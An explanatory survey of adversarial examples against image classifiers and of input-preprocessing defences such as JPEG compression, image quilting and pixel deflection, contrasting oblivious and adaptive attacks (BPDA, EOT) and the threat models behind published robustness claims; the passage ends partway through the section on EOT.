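# Small, Localised Perturbations as a Threat Model for Input-Preprocessing Defences

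## Adversarial examples, input preprocessing and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed the values in a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, changed its answer to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence (example reprinted in Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*).

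Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and instead compress, smooth or rebuild each image before classification, in the hope of removing adversarial noise. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five such transformations, including JPEG compression, in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*. They argued that one of them should work because adversarial perturbations "tend to be small and localized". Whether this justifies a defence depends on what "small" means, who the attacker is and what the attacker knows.

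### The defended model

The defended model computes f(g(x)), where x is the image, g is the preprocessor and f is the classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that g(x) ≈ x in many such defences. The preprocessor has to return something close to the original image, or the classifier will start to fail on ordinary images. This makes the defender's task difficult, because g must keep nearly everything in the image and still remove the attacker's perturbation.

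An altered image x′ is an adversarial example for the defended model if it lies within some allowed distance of x and f(g(x′)) is wrong. The definition of "wrong" varies slightly between papers. Athalye and colleagues compare the output with the true label, while Guo and colleagues count any change from the model's answer on the clean image, even if that answer was mistaken. Their ResNet-50 classifies at most 76% of clean test images correctly, so the choice of definition affects about a quarter of the images.

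Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines a targeted attack as one where the attacker picks the wrong class in advance. Guo and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because an untargeted attack there can succeed just by making the model confuse similar classes, such as German shepherd and Doberman.

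### How much the attacker may change

Researchers usually measure the change x′ − x with a norm, which gives its size as a single number, and cap that number at the perturbation budget, ε.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value in the image. At ε = 8/255, which many papers write as 0.031, each value may move up or down by 8 of the 255 levels between black and full brightness, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, and the attacker may change all of them at once. Guo and colleagues' images measure 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 values. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), a recent test of compression as a defence, uses limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

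The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of a perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can make small changes to many values or large changes to a few. Changing all 150,528 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 12.2 (on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1). Changing only a 7-by-7 square from black to white gives almost the same length. An ℓ2 budget of 12.2 therefore allows either perturbation, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 rules out the square.

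Neither norm restricts where the changes fall. Limiting the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, comes closer to making a perturbation localised, but the changed pixels can still be scattered across the image. An adversarial patch confines the changes to one small region but does not limit their size, so the perturbation is localised but can be large.

Guo and colleagues measure the strength of an attack in yet another way, by the normalised ℓ2-dissimilarity. For each image they divide the length of the change by the length of the image itself, then average over the N test images:

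(1/N) Σ ‖xₙ − xₙ′‖₂ / ‖xₙ‖₂

If every value in a picture with a root-mean-square of 0.5 changes by 8/255, the dissimilarity is 0.0314/0.5, or about 0.06. The same noise on a picture half as bright gives twice the dissimilarity. The measure therefore describes the average strength of an attack across a set of images and does not correspond to a fixed limit on the change to each pixel.

All of these budgets are rough approximations of what a person would not notice. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that shifting a photograph by one pixel produces a large ℓ2 distance but no visible difference, while noise well within a budget can be visible on a smooth surface. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call norm-bounded attackers a highly limited model of real threats, but keep the model because it is exact enough to test and because a system that fails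 against such an attacker will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

### One step and many steps

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and adjust the image to raise the loss. For each value in the image, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises.

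The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the true label. Taking the sign discards the gradient's magnitude, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, which makes the perturbation about as far from localised as possible. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, likewise describes the method as perturbing every input dimension with equal strength.

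Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such tiny changes matter. The model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the average size of a weight is m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. This effect grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel.

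Their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fit this account. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. Training a network on digits with random noise of ±ε hardly helped (86.2%), whereas training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%. The damage depends much more on how the noise aligns with the gradient than on the amount of noise, so a preprocessor has to break that alignment.

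Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and enforces the budget each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. The update is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget. Under ℓ∞ the projection is plain clipping. Suppose a value starts at 120, the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2. Four steps upward bring it to 128; a fifth would make it 130, and the projection returns it to 128. Meanwhile the attacker recomputes the gradient at every step, so a value that began by rising may later turn round.

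Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture concerned networks with usable gradients, but a preprocessor may have none. The rounding in JPEG, for example, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. PGD can then stall on f(g(x)), the classifier applied to the preprocessed input, even though adversarial examples exist. Attackers can replace g with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients (BPDA) and, if the preprocessor is random, average over its draws (EOT).

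The meaning of ε can differ between papers. In the iterated FGSM of Guo and colleagues, as printed, ε is the size of each step and no projection follows, so ten steps could in principle change a value by 10ε. In their illustration, ε = 0.03 corresponds to a normalised dissimilarity of 0.075.

### Robust accuracy

A defender wants to know the share of test images that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Carlini and colleagues explain that this is usually intractable to compute, because it requires a search through every allowed change to each image, whereas average performance needs only a sample of images. Researchers therefore run particular attacks and report robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under those attacks. A better attack can only lower this figure, so it is an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible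 attacker.

Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. If one attack fools images 1 to 300 out of 1,000 and another fools images 201 to 500, the accuracy to report is 50%, not the 70% measured against either attack alone.

Robust accuracy also depends on how much the attacker knows. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, to resist PGD. Its accuracy was 64% when the attacker had to build the adversarial examples on a different model, and 46% when the attacker had access to the network itself. Athalye and colleagues later attacked the same defence with their own methods at ε = 0.031 and measured 47% accuracy, unusually close agreement for this field.

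### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what the attacker wants, may change and knows. Knowledge causes the most confusion, so it helps to take it piece by piece. For a preprocessing defence these pieces matter:

- **The classifier's architecture and weights.** With these the attacker can compute gradients of f.
- **The preprocessor.** An attacker may be unaware that g exists, may be able to run it on images of their choice, or may have its full code and settings and differentiate through it where the mathematics allows.
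- **The distribution of its randomness.** One of Guo and colleagues' defences drops each pixel with probability 0.5. An attacker can know that rule.
- **The random draws.** These are the particular pixels that drop out when the defender processes a particular image.
- **Query access.** The attacker submits inputs and sees outputs, either the winning label or the scores for all classes. Queries can replace gradients, at a price: Mucsányi and colleagues work out that estimating one gradient for a 200-by-200 colour image by small trial changes takes 120,001 queries.

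Even a strict evaluation lets the defender keep the random draws secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each image meets both conditions. A single random vector that the defender adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

Most papers summarise what the attacker knows with a colour term such as "white-box" or "grey-box", but they use these terms inconsistently. Guo and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who has the classifier's weights but does not know that a preprocessor stands in front of it. Räber and colleagues call the same setting black-box, as does *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022). Under the scheme in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*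 (2021), this is a white-box attacker of the model with zero knowledge of the defence, and "gray box" refers to partial knowledge of the model, such as its training data.

| | Knows the classifier, unaware of the preprocessor | Knows of the preprocessor, can only run it forwards | Knows both in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | grey-box | no name | no name |
| Räber and colleagues | black-box | grey-box | white-box |
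| Carlini and Wagner (for detectors) | zero-knowledge | no name | perfect-knowledge |
| Athalye and colleagues | oblivious | no name | white-box, without the random draws |

A "grey-box" result from 2017 and one from 2025 can therefore describe quite different attackers. From here on, an *oblivious attacker* attacks the classifier without taking the preprocessor into account. A *white-box attacker* knows the classifier and the preprocessor in full, including the distribution of any randomness, but not the actual random draws. An *adaptive attack* is designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. A researcher who has all of the defender's code but runs an off-the-shelf attack with default settings has white-box access, but the attack is not adaptive.

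### Two claims in "small and localised"

In these terms, the remark about small, localised noise contains two claims. The first is that the attacker must keep x′ within ε of x. The defender stipulates this limit, which critics can call unrealistic but no experiment can refute. The second is a prediction of erasure, meaning that f(g(x′)) still gives the right label for every x′ within the limit. A single misclassified x′ within that limit can refute this claim about f and g.

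Limiting the size of a perturbation does not guarantee that preprocessing will erase it. Suppose the preprocessing function g sorts the 256 brightness levels into eight bins of 32 and replaces each value with the midpoint of its bin. A value of 112 is in the middle of a bin, so a change of 8 levels either way disappears. A value of 126 is near the edge of a bin, so raising it by 8 moves it into the next bin and changes the output by 32 levels, four times the original change. Only an experiment can determine whether an image has enough pixels near bin edges, and whether changing them changes the label.

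A further difficulty is that "tend to be" describes the perturbations that existing attacks had produced. Those attacks targeted f alone, so they did not favour noise that would survive g.

Researchers have drawn three conclusions about input-preprocessing defences. Those who build them hold that adversarial noise differs enough from natural image content for a good preprocessor to remove it. In 2025, Räber and colleagues still found that compression models with realistic reconstructions are markedly harder to attack, even for an adaptive attacker. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim that a defence withstands every allowed change must be tested by someone who knows the preprocessor, and they see "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes white-box testing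 as the most common practice in the field. The third conclusion is that a defence can be worth having against the less informed attackers a deployed system is likely to meet, since, as Guo and colleagues observe, an adversary in most practical settings has no direct access to the model.

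## The case for removing small, localised noise

Nearly every image-classification dataset consists of JPEG files, so the photographs a network learns from have already lost the information that JPEG compression discards. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) therefore considers compression as a possible defence. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids, and nothing in training makes a network behave sensibly outside that part, so adversarial examples probably lie there. The region of natural images cannot be described exactly, but for these datasets it lies within the set of images that JPEG can produce, and compressing an altered image returns the image to that set. If the perturbation points almost directly out of the set, compression should remove it.

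One study attacked OverFeat, a 2013 ImageNet classifier, by applying FGSM to the ImageNet validation images, then compressed each altered image at quality 75 out of 100. OverFeat classified 58% of the clean images correctly.

| Change to each value (levels out of 255) | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of the lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
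| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

The idea does well against the smallest attack, and a control experiment strengthens it. Dziugaite and colleagues took the change that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled it at random among the pixels, and added the shuffled version to the attacked image. The shuffled change is exactly as large as the original but has none of its structure. Accuracy was then only 7%, so JPEG's particular changes counteract the attack rather than just disturbing the noise.

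JPEG regains much less accuracy against the larger attacks, and Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that compression was "far from a solution". Even their largest perturbation was barely visible to an untrained eye, so a perturbation can escape notice and still be several times too large for JPEG to remove. The researchers also said they did not yet understand why compression reverses the small perturbations.

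### Discarding what people cannot see

In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) based their case on human vision. JPEG discards information that people do not notice, and people usually do not notice adversarial noise, so compression has a good chance of discarding it, whatever the attack or target network. The encoder stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, splits the picture into small blocks, rewrites each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily. A perturbation that changes sharply from pixel to pixel consists largely of fine patterns.

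Das and colleagues tested small networks on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs in 43 classes, against FGSM and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the boundary between two classes as flat, steps just across it, and repeats until the label changes. Heavier compression removed more of the attack until the damage from compression itself began to cause errors. To deal with this damage, they retrained the networks, which they called vaccination. They trained nine further networks on images at JPEG qualities from 100 down to 20, had each network classify each test image at all nine qualities, and chose the label with the most of the 81 votes.

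On CIFAR-10, the vote raised accuracy from 29.0% to 79.6% under FGSM and from 27.4% to 82.7% under DeepFool, compared with 83.2% on clean images. On the traffic signs, it raised accuracy from 41.0% to 73.4% under FGSM and from 68.2% to 91.7% under DeepFool. All these attacks targeted the original network without input compression.

The DeepFool figures probably overstate how well the defence works. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool lost most of its effect even at JPEG quality 100, where compression rounds very little, and Das and colleagues suspected that storing colour at a lower resolution was enough to undo the attack. DeepFool stops as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary, so a slight disturbance can push the image back. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) also found DeepFool easier to defend against than attacks that use up a fixed budget,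 and offered the same explanation.

In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) found that heavier compression helps against stronger attacks. They compared JPEG with JPEG2000, a later format that does not divide the image into blocks, on 1,000 ImageNet images. Under an iterated form of FGSM, JPEG2000 raised accuracy from 1.6% to 51.1% at its strongest setting, but to only 4.5% at the mildest. Aydemir and colleagues credited the gains to the loss of fine detail, and suggested that mild compression fails because it also preserves the noise when it closely preserves the attacked image. Their tables do not report accuracy on clean images after the same compression, so any loss of accuracy from the strongest setting is unknown.

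JPEG discards only some of the detail that people cannot see, so invisible noise can survive compression and still affect the classifier. Räber and colleagues tried to remove more of this noise with a better compressor. They drew on earlier research showing that classifiers rely partly on fragile features, which adversarial examples exploit. A learned codec, a neural network trained to compress images in ways people find acceptable, might drop those features and still return a natural-looking picture.

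They tested this on ten easy ImageNet classes. Under an attack that ignored the compression, with a budget of 8/255, a vision transformer's accuracy was 1% with no defence, 56% with JPEG, and 97% and 98% with two learned codecs. When the attack took the compression into account, accuracy with the same three defences was 4%, 20% and 8%. Räber and colleagues, in a later test of compression, identified shortcomings in this evaluation and credited the remaining robustness to the realism of the reconstructed images, not to compression as such.

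### From cropping to quilting

Guo and colleagues wanted a preprocessor that still works when the attacker has information about the defence, and they thought existing preprocessing was too simple to remove enough noise. Their five transformations range from cropping the image to rebuilding it from pieces of other photographs.

Cropping and rescaling leaves the noise in the image but moves it. The defender cuts 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from the 224-by-224 image, enlarges each to full size, classifies them all and averages the predictions. Each crop covers about 16% of the picture, and enlarging it stretches the noise about two and a half times in each direction. The noise then no longer lines up with the gradient the attacker followed.

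Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value from 8 bits to 3, which leaves eight levels and erases small changes unless the value is near the boundary between two levels. Guo and colleagues used JPEG compression at quality 75, as Dziugaite and colleagues had. Researchers still use both settings as baselines, for example in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026).

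Total variance minimisation throws away part of the image and rebuilds it. For each colour value at each pixel, the defender flips a fair coin to decide whether to keep the value or drop it. The defender then looks for the simplest image that roughly agrees with the kept values. Let x be the incoming image, X a mask with 1 for every kept value and 0 for every dropped one, and z the reconstruction. The defender solves

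min over z of ‖X ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here ⊙ means multiplication value by value, so the first term measures disagreement only at the kept values. The second term, the total variation, measures roughness. Within each colour channel, it takes the difference between each row of pixels and the row above, and between each column and the one before, and adds up the lengths of these differences. The weight λ, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.03, determines how much disagreement the defender accepts in return for a smoother image.

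The equation in Guo and colleagues' paper has 1 − X where this one has X. Their version would fit the reconstruction to the dropped values, which conflicts with their own description. Their released code fits the kept values and fills in the dropped ones from neighbouring values.

A simplified example, with a single row of values and plain differences between neighbours, shows how the method separates noise from content. Suppose six values on a grey wall should all be 120, but an attacker has moved them alternately up and down by 8 levels, to 128, 112, 128, 112, 128 and 112. The five steps between neighbours add up to 80. A flat reconstruction at 120 reduces that sum to zero and differs from each kept value by only 8. The method keeps the edge of a doorway, where the values drop from 120 to 20, because blurring it would not reduce the sum. The steps there add up to at least 100 however gradual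 the change is.

Guo and colleagues had this method in mind when they wrote that the reconstruction does not contain the perturbations because these "tend to be small and localized". "Localized" makes more sense as a claim about neighbouring pixels than as a claim that the noise is confined to one part of the picture, since FGSM changes practically every value. The noise at one pixel is hard to predict from the noise at the next, so filling in a dropped pixel from its surroundings does not restore its noise. But the method also keeps about half of the values, chosen at random, along with their noise. For those values, it depends on the noise being small enough for the smoothing to flatten.

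Guo and colleagues support this case with an example in which the noise in a plain background almost vanishes after reconstruction, but they do not measure how localised the noise is across their test images. The reconstruction also damages textured areas, but they expected this to do little harm because the damage was not designed to mislead the classifier.

Image quilting discards every pixel the attacker has touched. The defender first collects a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from clean training photographs. At each position on a grid over the incoming image, the defender then pastes in either the clean patch that most resembles what is there or a random one of the ten closest. Where patches overlap, an algorithm finds the least visible seam. The released code overlaps patches by two pixels by default, so a 224-by-224 image takes a 73-by-73 grid of 5,329 patches.

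Guo and colleagues argue that the quilted image consists only of pixels that the adversary did not modify, and that a library of real patches is unlikely to contain adversarial structures. Both points are reasonable, but the attacked image still determines which patches the defender picks, so an attacker who cannot add pixels to the quilt may still be able to influence its composition.

### Using the position of the noise

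*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that most attacks search the whole image for useful changes, regardless of where the object is, which sounds like the opposite of localised noise. Classifiers, however, respond most strongly to the region that contains the object. The background therefore holds plenty of adversarial noise and relatively little that the classifier needs, so a defender can accept more damage there.

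The defender picks a random pixel, may overwrite it with another random pixel from a small window around it, and repeats this 100 times. A heat map of the object gives each pixel a value v between 0 and 1, and the defender overwrites a picked pixel with probability 1 − v. For example, the probability is 90% for a background pixel with v = 0.1 and 10% for a pixel on the object with v = 0.9.

The usual way to draw the map highlights the regions that support the predicted class, but under attack that class is wrong. Prakash and colleagues found that a successful attack tends to leave the classifier's other leading candidates in place. They therefore take a weighted average of the maps for the top five classes, halving the weight with each rank. A final stage rewrites the image as a sum of wavelets, patterns that each have a position and a scale, and shrinks their coefficients towards zero, which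 removes the weakest entirely.

Prakash and colleagues tested ResNet-50 only on ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly when clean, and took a majority vote over ten runs of the defence. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 81.5% under FGSM and from 4.8% to 98.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the label. With the defence, accuracy on clean images was 98.9%. The attacker was unaware of the defence in every test. They describe this setting as white-box because the attacker sees the classifier's weights, but they call such attacks black-box when comparing their method with other defences. They left out PGD because they said it does not scale well to large images, but Räber and colleagues ran it on ImageNet in 2025.

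In the breakdown of these results, the position of the noise plays only a small role. Prakash and colleagues measured the share of successful attacks that the defence reversed, with and without the heat map. Before the wavelet stage, adding the map raised this share from 73.5% to 74.6% for FGSM and from 88.0% to 91.2% for iterated FGSM, but lowered it slightly for DeepFool.

Swapping pixels mattered far more than the wavelet stage. Even without that stage, it brought accuracy under FGSM to 79.7%, although 100 swaps affect only about 0.1% of the pixels. Nearly all of the adversarial noise was still in the image when the classifier recovered the right label, so the result is much better evidence that these attacks were fragile than that the defence removes noise. It is also hard to reconcile with the control experiment of Dziugaite and colleagues, in which random noise across the whole image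 did not restore accuracy. Neither group explains why a hundred swapped pixels should do better, though they used different networks and attack strengths.

### How Guo and colleagues tested their defences

Guo and colleagues tested four attacks on ImageNet: FGSM, iterated FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. With no defence, FGSM fooled ResNet-50 in 80–90% of cases, and the other three attacks fooled it almost every time. The researchers then varied what the attacker had access to, but never gave the attacker access to the transformation.

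In the first experiment, an oblivious attacker had access to the exact classifier. With averaging over 30 crops, the network classified 40–60% of the attacked images correctly. With total variance minimisation or quilting, it classified 30–40% correctly, compared with 76% for the undefended network on clean images. Guo and colleagues point out that cropping had an advantage because the network had seen randomly cropped images in training but none of the other transformations. Quilting lost hardly any accuracy as the attack grew stronger, but it greatly reduced accuracy on clean images.

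They next trained new networks on transformed images and tested them on the same adversarial images. The attacker had made those images for the original ResNet-50, so this was a transfer attack, in which examples made for one network are used against another. Quilting now withstood 80–90% of the attacks, even when the normalised dissimilarity approached 0.08.

To improve accuracy further, Guo and colleagues combined the defences. They gave the quilting prediction half the weight, split the other half among ten total-variance reconstructions, and averaged over ten random crops. With Inception-v4, a different and more accurate network, this combination was about 71% accurate under all four transfer attacks and 75% accurate on clean images.

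In the last setting, the attacker had access to the retrained network itself but still not to the transformation. The table shows accuracy in per cent at an average dissimilarity of about 0.06.

| Defence | Network the attacker used | No attack | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best combination (Inception-v4) | original ResNet-50 | 75.1 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 70.5 |
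| Quilting (ResNet-50) | original ResNet-50 | 70.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 64.1 |
| Quilting (ResNet-50) | the retrained network | 69.7 | 39.6 | 33.2 | 34.5 | 30.5 |
| Total variance minimisation (ResNet-50) | the retrained network | 66.3 | 31.4 | 41.0 | 44.7 | 48.4 |
| Cropping (ResNet-50) | the retrained network | 65.4 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 41.1 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | the defended network | 80.3 | 69.2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 22.2 |

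In the two quilting rows, accuracy depends heavily on the attacker's access. Both rows use a ResNet-50 trained on quilted images, under attacks of about the same strength. Accuracy is about 65% when the attacker works from the original network, but falls to between 31% and 40% when the attacker works from the retrained one, even though the attacker still knows nothing about the quilting. Much of the success under transfer attacks therefore came from the attacker having the wrong network, and removing noise can explain only part of it. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG, the simplest ways to erase small changes, were weak when the attacker worked from the retrained network.

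The bottom row shows a competing defence, which trains a network on adversarial examples made for several other networks. It did best against FGSM, the attack it had trained on, and very poorly against DeepFool. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours their defences in one respect, because only theirs are partly hidden from the attacker.

They are less careful with their labels. At one point they describe the defences as fairly robust "in the white-box setting", and their released code has two attack types, "blackbox" and "whitebox". A reader could easily mistake the white-box setting for a test against an attacker who knew everything.

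### Claims about an attacker who knows the transformation

Guo and colleagues made claims about a fully informed attacker, citing Kerckhoffs's principle. This 1883 rule from military cryptography holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. They used it to criticise defences that build assumptions about the attack into the model, since an attacker can change the attack. They wanted their own transformation, ideally, to make the model hard to attack even when the adversary knows both the classifier and the transformation.

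They gave two reasons to expect this of total variance minimisation and quilting. One is that both are hard to differentiate. They thought a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its surroundings, was probably a weak defence because an attacker can compute gradients through it. Total variance minimisation requires solving an optimisation problem. Quilting selects whole patches, so a slight change to the image usually has no effect, but it can suddenly bring in a different patch. Prakash and colleagues likewise present pixel deflection as an answer to attackers who differentiate through the defence.

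The other reason is randomness. The defender draws new pixels or patches each time, so the attacker needs a perturbation that works across the possible reconstructions, which is harder than fooling the classifier on one fixed image. Based on their results, Guo and colleagues called randomness "particularly crucial" and expected total variance minimisation and quilting to be stronger than any fixed procedure such as JPEG.

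Both reasons concern how hard it is to find an adversarial example. The remark about small, localised noise is instead that the reconstruction no longer contains the noise. If that held for every allowed perturbation, it would not matter whether the attacker could compute a gradient.

Earlier work had already suggested that a defence can clean up known attacks without resisting new ones. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which Gu and Rigazio trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, to remove adversarial noise. It removed the noise effectively, but the autoencoder and classifier together were even easier to attack than the classifier alone.

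Guo and colleagues did not run the corresponding test on their own defences. They planned to study attacks "specifically designed to circumvent" their transformations in future work. Xie (2019) notes in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* that attackers who knew the transformations later got round them by approximating the gradients.

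## The case for testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Athalye and colleagues ran the experiment that Guo and colleagues had planned. They attacked all five transformations knowing fully how each one works, and accuracy with the strongest one fell to zero. Their reasons for testing a defence this way don't depend on that result, and start with what a claim of robustness covers.

A claim that a defence is robust within a perturbation budget covers every image within that budget. As Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker therefore only has to find one way past the defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A failed attack supports the defender's claim only to the extent that the attack was good at finding images that defeat the defence.

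An oblivious attack is poor at finding images that fool f and g together because it searches only for images that fool f. If the noise vanishes, the experimenter learns only that the one image it found does not fool the combination, and all the other images within the budget remain untested.

Athalye and colleagues therefore want every defence proposal to include a serious attempt at an adaptive attack. They compare the final attack to held-out test data. Researchers can tune a preprocessor until it defeats the attacks they know, just as they can tune a model until it does well on the data they have, so only an attack designed afterwards gives fresh evidence. If they then modify the defence, they need a new attack. Räber and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Tramèr and others, still list half-hearted attacks on one's own defence as a common pitfall.

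Athalye and colleagues do not accept the attacker's computing time as protection either. Making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. The same objection applies to the randomness and non-differentiability that Guo and colleagues relied on.

A defender who claims only to stop attackers unaware of the preprocessor makes a narrower claim, and tests with oblivious attacks can support it.

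### Shattered gradients and BPDA

The obvious adaptive attack is to run PGD on f(g(x)) instead of f(x). It often fails, and several research groups had taken that failure as evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues traced many of these failures to *obfuscated gradients*, which are gradients that the defence's design makes useless to an attacker. They may be missing or wrong (shattered), change with each random draw (stochastic), or shrink to nothing or grow without limit in a long computation (vanishing or exploding). In each case, adversarial examples can still exist within the budget, but the attacker needs another way to find them.

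Rounding shatters gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient of the defended model is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ ∇f(z), with z = g(x)

where the matrix J(x) describes how each value that g puts out responds to each value that goes in. If g rounds, J(x) is zero almost everywhere, and so is the whole product, however steep f may be.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) replaces J(x) with the corresponding matrix of a smooth substitute, while the real preprocessor still produces z. If g(x) ≈ x, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The formula then becomes

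∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), with z = g(x)

The attacker preprocesses the current image, calculates the classifier's gradient at the preprocessed image, and uses that gradient to update the unprocessed image. This only roughly approximates the true gradient, so the attack usually needs more steps than one that uses exact gradients.

For example, suppose a model has a single input value, x. The function g rounds x to the nearest multiple of 0.25, the classifier gives the rounded value z a score of f(z) = 4(z − 0.6), and the sign of the score decides the class. At x = 0.60, rounding gives 0.50 and the score is −0.4. The true gradient of f(g(x)) is 0, because a tiny change to x leaves the rounded value at 0.50, so PGD has no direction to follow. BPDA instead uses the slope of f, which is 4, so the attacker raises x.

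Suppose the attacker moves in steps of 0.01. The output does not change at 0.61 or 0.62, but the substitute gradient is still 4, so the attacker continues. At 0.63 the value rounds to 0.75, the score jumps to 0.6, and the class changes. Rounding enlarged the attacker's 0.03 change in x to 0.25, more than eight times as much.

An oblivious attacker who wanted the smallest possible change would have stopped much earlier. The boundary for f alone is at 0.60, so moving to 0.601 is enough to make the score positive. Rounding returns 0.601 to 0.50, so the defence appears to work, even though rounding magnifies the other change, which is also small.

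The identity is a useful substitute for this g, even though the slope of g is never 1, because g(x) stays close to x. Over many pixels, the output therefore moves about as far as the input. Suppose the pixel values are spread evenly between the rounding points and the attacker raises them all by 0.03. About 12% of them then cross a rounding edge and move by 0.25, while the rest don't change. The average movement is 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, the same as without rounding. In a linear classifier, the expected push towards the wrong class is therefore also the same, although it comes from fewer pixels.

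The closeness that preserves accuracy on clean images therefore also lets the attacker replace the preprocessor with the identity when calculating gradients.

The attacker must still run the real preprocessor on the forward pass. If BPDA used the identity in both directions, it would be the oblivious attack on f. When Athalye and colleagues used a substitute in both directions, the attack had no effect on PixelDefend and was many times weaker than proper BPDA against thermometer encoding.

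Attackers sometimes need a substitute other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The identity cannot replace this step because it would output one number where the encoding outputs ten. Athalye and colleagues instead replaced each abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp when calculating gradients. The defence's designers had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own attack at ε = 0.031, and BPDA reduced this to 0%.

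BPDA can help even when software can calculate the exact gradient. Räber and colleagues tested Hyperprior, a learned image codec, in front of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 8/255. When the attacker used the codec's own gradients, accuracy was 78.72%, about the same as on clean images. Replacing those gradients with random noise made little difference to the attack, so they held almost no useful information. Accuracy fell to 3.18% when the attacker substituted the identity for the codec in the gradient calculation, and to 0.02% with a neural network trained to imitate the codec. Even an oblivious attack reduced it to 27.16%.

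### Random preprocessing and EOT

A random preprocessor gives a different gradient each time it runs. Suppose raising a pixel increases the loss by 3 under one random crop and decreases it by 1 under each of two others, all equally likely. An attacker who samples one crop will lower that pixel two times out of three. But raising it increases the loss by 1/3 on average, so the attacker should raise it.

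Expectation over Transformation (EOT) follows the average. If T is the distribution of the defender's random transformations and t is one draw from it, the attacker works with the average output of f(t(x)). An average is a weighted sum, so its gradient is the average of the separate gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))], with t drawn from T

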